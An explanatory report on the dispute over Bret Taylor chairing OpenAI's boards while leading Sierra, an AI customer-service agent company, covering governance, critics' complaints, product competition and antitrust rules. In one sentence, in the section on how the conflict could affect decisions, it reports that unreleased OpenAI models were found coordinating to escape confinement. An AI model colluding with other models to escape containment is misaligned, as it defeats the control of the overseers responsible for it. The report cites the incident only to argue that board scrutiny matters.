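# Bret Taylor as chair of OpenAI and chief executive of Sierra: the conflict-of-interest dispute

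## Taylor's two posts and how OpenAI's board works

Bret Taylor, an American software executive, chairs the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and is chief executive of Sierra, which he co-founded to sell AI agents to businesses. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as changing a customer's order, as well as to answer questions. Sierra builds its agents on large general-purpose AI models, known as foundation models, and pays OpenAI and other suppliers to use them. Critics object to one person holding both jobs, but Taylor sees no inherent conflict between them.

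### How Taylor became chair

Before taking either post, Taylor, born in 1980, led the team at Google that co-created Google Maps. He was later chief technology officer of Facebook, and then founded Quip, which made document-editing software. Salesforce, a business-software company, bought Quip in 2016, and Taylor rose there to co-chief executive. He also chaired Twitter's board when Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and ran the contentious negotiations with Musk, according to Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*. He left Salesforce at the end of January 2023 and founded Sierra the next month with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive.

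Nine months later, on November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Almost all of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. On November 22 OpenAI reinstated Altman under a settlement that replaced most of the directors. The interim board had three members: Taylor as chair, the economist Lawrence Summers (who has since left), and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and the only director who stayed from the old board. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024.

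Taylor was already well into preparing Sierra's launch when he accepted the OpenAI chair. Newspapers had reported in February 2023 that he was starting an AI company, so the people who negotiated the settlement could easily have known about it. His position is much the same as that of a sitting chair who founds a company in the same industry, though he reached it differently. Taylor told Robison that he took the role because he cared about OpenAI's mission and had feared, over the weekend of Altman's dismissal, that it was at risk.

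### What Sierra sells

Sierra, which launched publicly in February 2024, sells large companies AI agents that answer their customers' calls and messages. The company that buys an agent sets its goals and limits. Sierra's AI tool Ghostwriter then builds, tests and deploys the agent, and reviews past conversations for possible improvements. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the insurer Guardian recently handed Sierra a million dental calls a year. The agents can now also take card payments over the phone. Sierra says that almost half of the fifty largest American companies on the Fortune list are customers.

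Sierra's unusual pricing has some bearing on the dispute. Business software companies usually charge per "seat", that is, per employee who uses the software. Foundation model companies charge per token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Sierra charges for outcomes. In Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Taylor and Bavor give as examples a resolved problem, a new loan, an insurance claim paid and a subscriber who decides not to cancel. Sierra earns nothing from a conversation that ends without the agreed result, even though its agent has used tokens. Taylor and Bavor promise customers that they need not worry about token spending, so Sierra pays for the models. It therefore earns its fee on each outcome minus the cost of the models and other expenses, and OpenAI sets the price of some of those models.

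The company has grown fast:

- By its launch in February 2024 it had raised $110 million, from the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Benchmark.
- In May 2026 it raised $950 million at a valuation of $15.8 billion.
- On November 23, 2026 it announced a round of $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, which Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners are leading.

Sierra has not announced that its November funding round, at a $30 billion valuation, has closed. Taylor and Bavor wrote "We're raising" when they announced it.

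Sierra also says its annual recurring revenue passed $400 million in October 2026. Annual recurring revenue is a projection, usually made by the company itself, of what its current business would bring in over a year at the same rate. At the announced price, investors would be paying roughly 75 times that figure, a valuation that depends almost entirely on future growth.

A good part of this wealth is Taylor's. *Forbes* estimated in November 2025, when Sierra was valued at $10 billion, that he owned roughly a quarter of the company. At a valuation of $30 billion, a quarter would be worth $7.5 billion. His share is probably smaller by now, since each new round issues shares to new investors, but it is very likely still worth a great deal.

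### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring announced on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation has ordinary shareholders but has also bound itself to a stated public purpose. OpenAI agreed to this structure after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and accepted conditions from them (the restructuring agreements).

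The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting and governance rights that only it has. These rights let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the stock when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft, and about 22.5% by late 2026. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by campaigners who had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says the Foundation has the sole right to hire the company's directors but a "non-exclusive" right to fire them, so it is not the only party that can remove one. The update also lists among the Foundation's powers the approval of safety and security decisions, up to stopping the release of a model.

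One board formally supervises the other, but the two have nearly the same members. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "fragmented governance". Before the summer of 2026, the Foundation's board had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the choice of two heads of banks as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), to its own board only. After these appointments, the membership is as follows.

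| Director | Background | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Member | Member |
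| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Member | Member |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Member | Member |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Member | Member |
| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | Member | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Member | Non-voting observer |
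| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Member | Non-voting observer |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up the company's entire board. If the Foundation's board considered replacing a company director, most of its members would themselves be company directors, and Taylor would ordinarily chair the meeting.

A chair has one vote, like every other director. The post's influence comes from leading meetings, helping to set the agenda and acting as the main link between the directors and the chief executive. The Foundation has had fewer checks than usual on that influence. Inside Philanthropy reported in June 2026 that the Foundation had been searching for an executive director since March and had not named one, which left its board and a newly hired staff to run a charity with some $130 billion in assets.

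Taylor still holds both posts in December 2026. The Foundation's September announcement identifies him as chair of both boards, and on November 23 Stanciuc described him as head of Sierra and chair of OpenAI's board. Neither company has announced a change since.

### What a director owes, and to whom

A charity has no owners, and its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that could do most tasks at least as well as people can.) OpenAI Group has the same mission, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states, but it also has shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must advance the mission and also consider the interests of everyone with a stake in the company. Unlike the Foundation's directors, the company's directors must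 therefore weigh profit along with the mission.

Nine people have to act for both the company and the charity. OpenAI says its structure makes the mission and commercial success "advance together", and perhaps they do much of the time. When they diverge, for example over whether to hold back a profitable model for more safety testing, the same people have to consider the question twice, once for the company and once for the charity. The whole board would face this difficulty even if Taylor had no role at Sierra. But as Sierra's chief executive, he also owes its shareholders his best efforts to make their company succeed, and he is a large shareholder himself.

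A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private interest could sway a judgment they owe to someone else, whether or not it does. Suppose a school governor has to help choose a firm to repaint the school, and her sister owns one of the firms bidding. The governor has a conflict of interest from the moment her sister's bid arrives, even if she goes on to choose fairly. If she showed her sister the rival bids, that would be misconduct, which is an act, whereas a conflict of interest is a position she is in. Similarly, a decision by OpenAI's board that changed the price of its models would change Sierra's costs, so Taylor would have a conflict of interest however he voted, even if the two companies did not compete for any customers.

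An independent director is a board member who is not in management and has no tie considered able to compromise their judgment. On the board of an apartment building, a resident who only lives there is independent. The paid building manager is not, and most people would say the same of a resident whose company has the cleaning contract. OpenAI lists Taylor as independent, along with every other director who was on the Foundation's board before the summer of 2026 except Altman, who runs the company.

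That definition depends on judgment, because directors of large companies usually have many business ties and somebody has to decide which ones matter. For example, Sierra names BNY, which Vince heads, as a customer. A software contract is an ordinary commercial tie, probably a small one for a bank of BNY's size, and a board may well find it harmless. Independence is also a general status, whereas a conflict of interest can arise over a single agenda item, so a director can be independent overall and still have a conflict on a particular decision.

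Recusal means staying out of a discussion and vote because of a conflict of interest. Taylor told Robison in 2024 that he could recuse himself at OpenAI "whenever there is a potential for overlap" with Sierra. Christiano's recusal applies at his other post, as an adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he has committed to staying out of all the center's OpenAI-related matters and all its model evaluations. His commitment is easier to apply than Taylor's because it names its subjects in advance, while Taylor's wording requires somebody to notice each overlap as it comes up.

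A director can also avoid a conflict by leaving the board. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, who had interests in other AI companies, gave up his seat at OpenAI in 2023 to avoid even the perception of a conflict.

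## The case against the double role and the case for it

### Hoffman's departure as a precedent

When Sierra launched, Robison compared Taylor's position with Hoffman's. Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, had resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that use OpenAI's technology, according to *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023). In 2022, he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a personal assistant called Pi and was developing language models to compete with OpenAI's.

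Taylor would seem to have a stronger reason to leave than Hoffman did, by the standard Hoffman applied to himself, since Hoffman only wanted to hold stakes in such companies and Taylor runs one. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber drew much the same distinction, considering Hoffman's conflicts potential and indirect, and D'Angelo's more direct and "too close". Taylor's position looks more like that of D'Angelo, whose company Quora has a chat product that partly relies on OpenAI's models and partly competes with them.

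In other ways Hoffman's position was worse. Inflection was building foundation models, which are OpenAI's core business, while Taylor says Sierra works at a different level. A venture investor's interests also change with every deal, so Hoffman would have had to watch for conflicts with a growing number of companies, while Taylor has one. Hoffman also did not apply the same rule everywhere. In December 2023 he still sat on Microsoft's board, although Microsoft's Copilot assistants competed with Pi. According to some later accounts, Altman pushed him off OpenAI's board, which would make his exit less voluntary. OpenAI did lose a director over ties that were in some respects weaker than Taylor's, but his departure set no rule for later directors.

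### The OpenAI Files

On June 18, 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which covers their concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. In the section on conflicts of interest, they named Taylor and Ogunlesi as directors who lead or fund companies that rely on OpenAI's technology, and argued that such ties may compromise OpenAI's mission, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*.

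The watchdogs also object more broadly to how OpenAI decides which directors are independent. They say OpenAI treats a director as independent if he or she owns no OpenAI equity. They argue that a director can also profit through an outside company that does business with OpenAI. Taylor could profit this way through Sierra without owning any OpenAI shares.

The concern was more pressing because in June 2025 OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to restructure the company and lift the caps on investors' profits, which had been as high as 100 times the original investment. Billions of dollars in new funding depended on the decision. The watchdogs complained that OpenAI had not announced any recusals, and The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) warned of "significant potential conflicts of interest"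 among the company's board members.

This part of the argument applies less strongly to Taylor than to a director with a direct stake in the outcome. Lifting the caps would have helped Sierra only indirectly, by giving OpenAI more money to improve its models, and Sierra's competitors could have bought the same models. A director may also have stepped aside without OpenAI announcing it.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, said that OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates "a fiduciary duty to humanity", meaning a legal duty to put humanity's interests first. His group and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, want OpenAI to vet its leaders carefully for conflicts of interest and to hold itself to an "unusually high standard", because its work may prove profoundly important. If they are right about the standard, a chair who runs one of the company's customers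 could be acceptable at an ordinary software firm but wrong for OpenAI, and the watchdogs would not need to show that Taylor voted badly.

Johnston had collected public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent a month on the report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). It runs to more than 50 pages and draws on over 200 sources, including corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news stories. Nolan (2025) observed in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press. Johnston called it "an archival project" that leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, but the report also proposes reforms. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge.

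The two groups say they received no funding, editorial direction or other help from Elon Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other OpenAI competitor. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and The Midas Project and Johnston later received subpoenas that Field connects to that legal battle in *Nonprofits That Lobbied to Regulate OpenAI Face Legal Subpoenas*. The groups' funding makes little difference to their argument about Taylor, because nobody disputes that he holds both posts or that Sierra buys OpenAI's models.

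### The complaint to the tax authority

The Midas Project also filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in 2025. A charity keeps its tax exemption only if its insiders do not use its assets to enrich themselves, so conflicts of interest on its board can become a tax matter. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* quotes the group as saying it had documented "rife conflicts of interest", a financial gain for Altman if OpenAI went for-profit, and "even potential misuse of charitable funds". The complaint focused on Altman's roles but named Taylor among the directors with financial conflicts.

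Running a company that buys from OpenAI would not by itself break the tax rules. The IRS would ask whether Taylor or Sierra had received something of value at the charity's expense, such as a discount on models that no other customer of Sierra's size could get. Nobody appears to have alleged such a discount.

The complaint has no publicly known outcome. This is little evidence about its merits, because American law generally bars the IRS from discussing a particular taxpayer's affairs. The OpenAI Foundation still operates as a charity.

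Other critics wanted changes that Taylor's resignation alone would not have achieved. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California's attorney general to halt the proposed restructuring and have OpenAI's charitable assets moved to one or more separate nonprofits, each with a "genuinely independent" board.

### How the conflict could affect a decision

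The watchdogs' point about Taylor is that Sierra relies on OpenAI. Whether that matters depends on which decisions it could affect, and how.

Critics openly point to a conflict over supply, because Sierra buys OpenAI's models. Suppose Sierra earned $1 for each problem its agent resolved and spent 20 cents of it on those models. If OpenAI cut its price by a quarter, Sierra would keep another 5 cents and OpenAI would lose 5 cents, unless the lower price brought OpenAI more business. A chair with a large stake in Sierra could therefore gain from a decision that cost OpenAI money. The risk is smaller because Sierra can move work to other suppliers if OpenAI becomes expensive. A board is also unlikely to set individual prices. It is more likely to discuss questions such as whether and how soon outside companies should get a new model, which could affect Sierra just as much.

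If OpenAI built a cheap customer-service agent, Sierra could lose customers. Taylor would then have a private reason to prefer that OpenAI stay out of the market, or that it build tools Sierra could use. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, told Meyer that "you cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit." He was discussing directors of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, so applying his rule to Taylor is an inference, and it depends on whether Sierra and OpenAI compete.

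Taylor's two roles could also conflict in the longer term. One segment of his interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, is titled "Is Sierra short AGI?" An investor who is "short" something profits when its value falls. Sierra would be short AGI if it depended on AI remaining too limited for companies to deploy without specialist help. Taylor would then have an interest in slower progress while chairing a board whose mission is to bring AGI about safely. But Sierra could easily benefit from faster progress instead, because better models would let its agents solve more problems and so earn more.

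**Information.** A chair may learn about unreleased models, planned products and future prices. Douglas Chia of Rutgers Law School told Meyer that some people think a director with a conflict must leave the board because he is "privy to too much confidential information for both companies." Chia was speaking generally, so applying this to Taylor is also an inference. The problem could arise even if Taylor acted honestly. If he heard in a board meeting that a much cheaper model was coming in June, he could hardly ignore that when planning Sierra's spending for July. He could also bring information to OpenAI, since Sierra buys from its rivals and he could learn about their plans as a customer.

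Taylor leads the board that supervises Altman, and Altman's managers decide how OpenAI treats its customers, including Sierra. A chair in that position might hesitate to challenge a chief executive whose goodwill helps his own company. This is an inference, and none of the critics discussed here makes the argument about Sierra.

Critics have accused Taylor of being too easy on Altman in a matter unrelated to Sierra. After Altman's return in 2023, Taylor and Summers oversaw an outside review of the events around his dismissal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, retells an account in which Altman got the two directors to look only for narrow, possibly criminal conduct, and calls the investigation "mostly fake". OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had carried out the review and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

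How firmly the board supervises managers matters a good deal. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes how OpenAI's employees discovered that unreleased models were coordinating to escape confinement and had to decide what to do. The campaigners argue that the nonprofit must ultimately answer for how OpenAI handled the incident. A chair who needed favors from management would be poorly suited to lead that kind of scrutiny. However, Taylor may need fewer favors than most. He is rich without OpenAI, Sierra has other suppliers, and the board can dismiss Altman, who has no such power over it.

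A sale of Sierra to OpenAI would be the clearest conflict, because Taylor would be on both sides of the negotiation. Chia told Meyer that opponents of a merger often sue, claiming that directors put their own interests ahead of shareholders'. This conflict would also be one of the easiest to handle, since everyone would know about it in advance and Taylor could stay out of the negotiation from the start.

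### Whether anyone alleges abuse

The watchdogs and the other critics discussed here do not accuse Taylor of using his role as OpenAI's chair to benefit Sierra. The watchdogs say his ties "may" compromise the mission and describe the board's conflicts as potential. They object to his position but have not identified a decision he made to benefit Sierra.

Altman has faced more specific conflict-of-interest claims than Taylor. In a letter to Altman dated May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million in 2021. The deal would reportedly have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. The committee refers to "potential" conflicts, but the reports identify a proposed deal in which Altman had a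 financial stake. No comparable report about Taylor and Sierra has surfaced, and the letter does not mention Taylor.

The absence of an allegation counts only modestly in Taylor's favor, because OpenAI's board meets in private and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about a private remark on pricing or an abandoned product plan. Critics would say this is why conflicts of interest matter, since outsiders have to trust a judgment they cannot check.

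### The case for keeping both posts

Taylor gave his own answer in February 2024, the week Sierra launched. "My job at OpenAI is really not around day-to-day operations but governance," he told Robison. Other people at OpenAI set model prices and choose product features. If most of the decisions that affect Sierra are of that kind, Taylor has little opportunity to favor it. This is a good answer to the worry about prices but a weaker one to the worry about strategy, because a board might well discuss entering a new market or cutting off a class of customers.

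He also described Sierra as a customer of OpenAI "in addition to a number of others", and said it worked at "a slightly higher altitude", meaning that it makes a product for businesses and is not trying to build AGI. The two companies' interests largely overlap, since Sierra does better when OpenAI's models improve and OpenAI earns more when Sierra's agents handle more calls. Their interests conflict over price and over which of them should sell the finished agent.

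Taylor offered to recuse himself in the remaining cases. As Chia explained to Meyer, American boards usually let a director who has disclosed a conflict keep both posts on condition of recusal. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors, a corporate governance firm, doubted that recusal could work for directors with competing AI interests, because AI touches "every aspect of operations and strategy". She was speaking about companies such as Microsoft, but her objection may apply even more strongly to OpenAI, which does little except AI.

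A more general argument is that a board needs people who understand the industry, and those people usually have interests in it. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies often invite such directors for their knowledge. The company then has to weigh the risk of a conflict against the loss of that knowledge, and judge whether it trusts the director not to misuse what he learns. Berger linked this to a local belief that value is created when knowledge moves between companies, which is also behind California's laws against noncompete agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. He also conceded that close ties among companies can encourage monopolies and bubbles.

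The argument is strong in OpenAI's case. A director who knew nothing about software would have to rely on Altman's managers to explain their work, and would struggle to tell when they had left something out. Taylor has run a large software company and chaired a board through a hostile public fight. In November 2023 OpenAI had only a few days to find someone with that kind of experience. But the argument supports giving him a seat more than making him chair. It also does not explain why the person with the knowledge must be running an AI company now, when a retired executive could bring much of the same experience with fewer ties.

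Much of Taylor's case therefore depends on his claim to Robison that Sierra does not compete directly with OpenAI. If that is right, he should seldom need to recuse himself, and OpenAI would lose little when he did. Otherwise, OpenAI's chair would have to miss much of the discussion of its strategy. Two companies can also start competing while a director is in office. Eric Schmidt sat on Apple's board while running Google, and resigned in 2009 after the two companies began to compete in smartphones.

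## Whether Sierra and OpenAI compete

Taylor's claim that Sierra does not compete directly with OpenAI was largely right when he made it in February 2024. It has become much harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI released its own customer-service agent.

Besides telling Robison that Sierra worked at a higher altitude, Taylor told Bloomberg Technology that it operated at a different layer of the AI "stack", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Chairman Bret Taylor Launches AI Chatbot Startup Sierra*. The stack is the chain of products behind an AI service, from chips at the bottom through foundation models and the tools for building on them to finished products at the top. Companies on different layers are usually each other's suppliers and customers, but a supplier becomes a competitor if it starts selling the same kind of product as its customer. In early 2024 OpenAI sold businesses ChatGPT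 and paid access to its models. A retailer that wanted an agent to process returns had to build one or buy it from a company such as Sierra.

### OpenAI's agent products

OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (March 2025) introduced what the company called its first building blocks for agents. The Responses API lets a developer's program have a model search the web, read files or operate a computer. The Agents SDK is free code for making several agents work together. OpenAI's sample program sets up a support agent that can file refund requests, a shopping assistant, and a third agent that sends each customer to the right one. The buyer pays for tokens and tool use and has to supply the engineers. A company with good engineers could use these tools to build its own substitute for Sierra. But OpenAI acknowledged that customers had found it hard to turn its models into agents reliable enough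 for real use, and Sierra's customers pay it largely to deal with that difficulty.

In October 2025, OpenAI added Agent Builder, a canvas on which staff could lay out an agent's steps by dragging and connecting boxes (*Introducing AgentKit*, 2025). OpenAI's example was a customer-service system with separate agents for returns, general questions and customers thinking of leaving. OpenAI charged only its usual model fees for Agent Builder. The tool came closer to replacing Sierra because a company needed less code, but the buyer still had to design, test and run the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Agent Builder on November 30 and directed users to the Agents SDK or to Workspace Agents in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* (Kobsik, 2026) describes Workspace Agents as mostly for internal use.

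Frontier, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, is a platform on which a large company can build and manage many agents, giving each one access to company data and limits on what it may do. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026) names Sierra as a "Frontier Partner", along with Decagon, which competes with Sierra. Partners work with OpenAI to learn what customers need and to design products for them. Frontier also accepts agents from outside suppliers, so a company could use it together with Sierra, or it could build its own agents on Frontier and do without Sierra. The example agent in OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) is much the same as what Sierra sells. It resolves a customer's problem from start to finish, looking up the customer's records, checking company policy, filing the change and passing hard cases to a person.

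In May OpenAI set up a majority-owned subsidiary, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion in initial investment. According to *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), its engineers work inside a customer's organization, choose a few processes with the managers there, and build systems for them on OpenAI's models. About 150 of the staff were to come from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that in July the subsidiary agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds. OpenAI did not disclose how the subsidiary would charge (WinBuzzer, 2026). The subsidiary competes mainly with consulting firms, and would replace Sierra only at a company that wanted a customer-service agent built to order.

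Presence, which OpenAI released on July 22, 2026, overlaps with Sierra far more directly. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (2026) describes agents that deal with a company's customers by voice and chat. In OpenAI's example, an agent handles a customer's billing problem by verifying who she is, looking up her account, applying the company's policy and taking an approved action. The company sets the policies, tests the agent in simulated conversations and decides when a person should take over. OpenAI also markets Presence for insurance claims and sales leads, which Sierra's agents handle too. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches Presence for Enterprise AI Agents* interprets the launch as a move from only supplying models into the software around them, which is roughly where Taylor had placed Sierra.

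How much business Presence could take from Sierra is less clear. OpenAI's main evidence that Presence works comes from its own English-language phone support line, where it says the agent resolves 75% of incoming problems without a person. The State of AI, a website on business uses of AI, points out that this is a single deployment in one language, and that OpenAI knows this work much better than any customer will know its own. The Spanish bank BBVA and the Japanese company SoftBank were still exploring or testing the product at launch. OpenAI offers it only to large companies it considers eligible, and OpenAI's engineers or selected partners lead every installation. It announced no price. For now, Presence could replace Sierra only at companies that OpenAI accepts. OpenAI also said it would keep selling its models to customers that build voice agents, so Presence does not mean that Sierra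 will lose its supplier.

### Sierra's products

Sierra has been expanding as well. Taylor and Bavor describe its agents as a company's "digital front door", the first place a customer goes to buy, complain or cancel. In August 2026 Sierra introduced agents that can follow up with an insurer's potential customers for months, until they buy or lose interest. OpenAI also offers Presence for outbound sales.

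The two companies' tools for building agents have also become more alike. In March 2026, Sierra launched Ghostwriter, which builds and improves agents. Presence uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study conversations that went badly and propose changes, which the customer's staff test and approve. The main difference is who does the work. Sierra says any team can build an agent on its platform, while every Presence customer needs engineers from OpenAI or its partners.

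Some of Sierra's products make OpenAI's more useful. Sierra's *Publish your agent to ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets a company put its Sierra agent inside ChatGPT with one click. A shopper could then change an order without leaving ChatGPT. The company reaches ChatGPT's users, who numbered over 800 million a week at the time, and people have another reason to open OpenAI's app.

Sierra's newest project concerns personal agents, which act for a consumer rather than a company. In October 2026 Sierra and Meta introduced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", a shared set of rules for how personal agents deal with businesses. In an example on the protocol's website, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and require the guest's approval for a booking. Version 1.0 came out in November. According to Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page,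 it is enabled for everyone who uses Muse, Meta's personal agent, and for every merchant on the shopping platform Shopify.

Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on a user's behalf, PPC Land reports. OpenAI wants to offer something similar. In February 2026 it hired Peter Steinberger, creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, to help build personal agents for everyday users, according to *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI to Build Personal AI Agents*. Sierra is therefore working closely with a competitor of ChatGPT, but this does not make Sierra a competitor too, because its agents answer for the businesses that deploy them. ChatGPT could in principle use the protocol as Muse does.

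OpenAI, however, already has its own protocol for shopping through AI agents, which it developed with the payments company Stripe. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by an independent site, finds that the two mostly solve different problems. OpenAI's covers shopping and payment, while Poppy covers what a customer has allowed an agent to do on her account. The site also expects some of the many new protocols to merge or fade. If OpenAI ever had to decide whether ChatGPT should support Poppy, its chair would be running one of the two companies that lead Poppy.

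### A bank's card disputes

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle card disputes. When a customer calls about a payment she does not recognize, the agent has to confirm her identity, find the payment, ask what happened, check the bank's rules, and then open a claim or pass her to a person. The bank could buy this agent from Sierra, have its own engineers build it on OpenAI's models, or apply for Presence.

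In an example with invented figures, the agent receives 100,000 disputes a year and settles 70,000 of them. Sierra charges $1 for each one settled. The models cost 10 cents per dispute, settled or not, and Sierra buys half of that model use from OpenAI. The example also uses a $1 charge for Presence because OpenAI has not published a price.

| The bank's choice | Bank pays | OpenAI receives | Sierra keeps after paying for models |
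|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from Sierra | $70,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Build its own agent on OpenAI's models | $10,000, plus its engineers' wages | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Buy Presence | $70,000 | $70,000 | Nothing |

With these numbers, OpenAI would take in fourteen times as much from Presence as from the same work done through Sierra. The difference in profit would be smaller, because OpenAI would use that money to pay its own engineers and cover the cost of running the models. OpenAI might earn more overall by supplying many companies like Sierra than by installing agents one bank at a time. But for this bank, OpenAI and Sierra would each prefer to be the seller.

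Sierra and OpenAI both sell to large banks. Sierra lists JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, Santander and HSBC among its customers. BBVA is helping OpenAI design Presence for financial customer service. It also tried out Frontier and is a founding partner of the Deployment Company. None of this shows that Sierra and OpenAI have bid for the same contract.

### Sierra's other suppliers and Alphabet's stake

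Sierra's agents use more than fifteen models, according to the company's *Constellation of models*. Some come from the leading AI companies, some are open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and some are Sierra's own. A fast model might look up an order during a phone call, while a slower one reads a long policy document. If one supplier's service starts to fail, Sierra's software automatically switches to an equivalent model from another supplier.

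Sierra does not name its suppliers there. Komo's *What tech stack does Sierra use?* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but this is weak evidence because Komo inferred the list from public signs such as job advertisements. But Taylor himself says OpenAI is only one of several suppliers, so OpenAI's chair runs a company that also pays OpenAI's rivals. Sierra's shareholders would want him to move work away from OpenAI whenever another model was better or cheaper, and OpenAI would lose the revenue.

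One of those shareholders is GV, the venture capital arm of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google makes the Gemini models that compete with OpenAI's. GV and the investment firm Tiger Global led Sierra's funding round in May 2026, according to the research firm Sacra, and GV is investing again in the November round. The size of GV's stake is not public. In the May round, investors paid $950 million at a valuation of $15.8 billion, which bought them about 6% of the company. At least five firms shared that round, so GV must have bought less than 6% in it. A stake of that size would give Alphabet little control over Sierra and no right to information about OpenAI. But Alphabet, which owns one of OpenAI's main competitors, still gains whenever Taylor makes Sierra more valuable.

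### The law on interlocking directorates

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. Its purpose is to prevent rivals from coordinating through a shared director, so a violation requires no proof of harm or bad intent. Recusal is not a defense, because holding both posts is itself the violation. The usual remedy is to resign from one of them.

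Section 8 covers private companies as well as publicly traded ones, although Meyer wrote that it applies only to the latter, which would exclude both Sierra and OpenAI. It applies to competing corporations, other than banks, that each have more than about $54 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly their net worth), a threshold the Federal Trade Commission adjusts every year. Sierra had over $1 billion in cash after its May round, according to Sacra, and OpenAI has raised far more. Taylor is a director of OpenAI Group and an officer of Sierra, so whether section 8 bars him from holding both positions would depend on whether the companies compete and by how much.

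Companies are competitors under section 8 if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. The law then compares their competing sales, meaning the revenue each company earned in its last full fiscal year from products that it sells in competition with the other. An overlap is exempt if any one of these is true:

- Either company's competing sales are below about $5.4 million.
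- Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total sales.
- Both companies' competing sales are below 4% of their own total sales.

The complaints against OpenAI to the IRS and California's attorney general concern tax and charity law, so applying section 8 to Taylor here is only an illustration, not a legal finding.

The last full year is 2025. Sierra has not published its revenue for that year, but in February 2026 it reported annual recurring revenue of just over $150 million. Its 2025 sales were almost certainly lower because it was growing quickly. If the companies competed in customer-service agents, nearly all of Sierra's sales would count as competing sales, so the overlap would not be exempt based on Sierra's figures. It would still be exempt if OpenAI's competing sales were below 2% of OpenAI's revenue. Press reports put that revenue at about $13 billion in 2025, which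 makes the threshold about $260 million.

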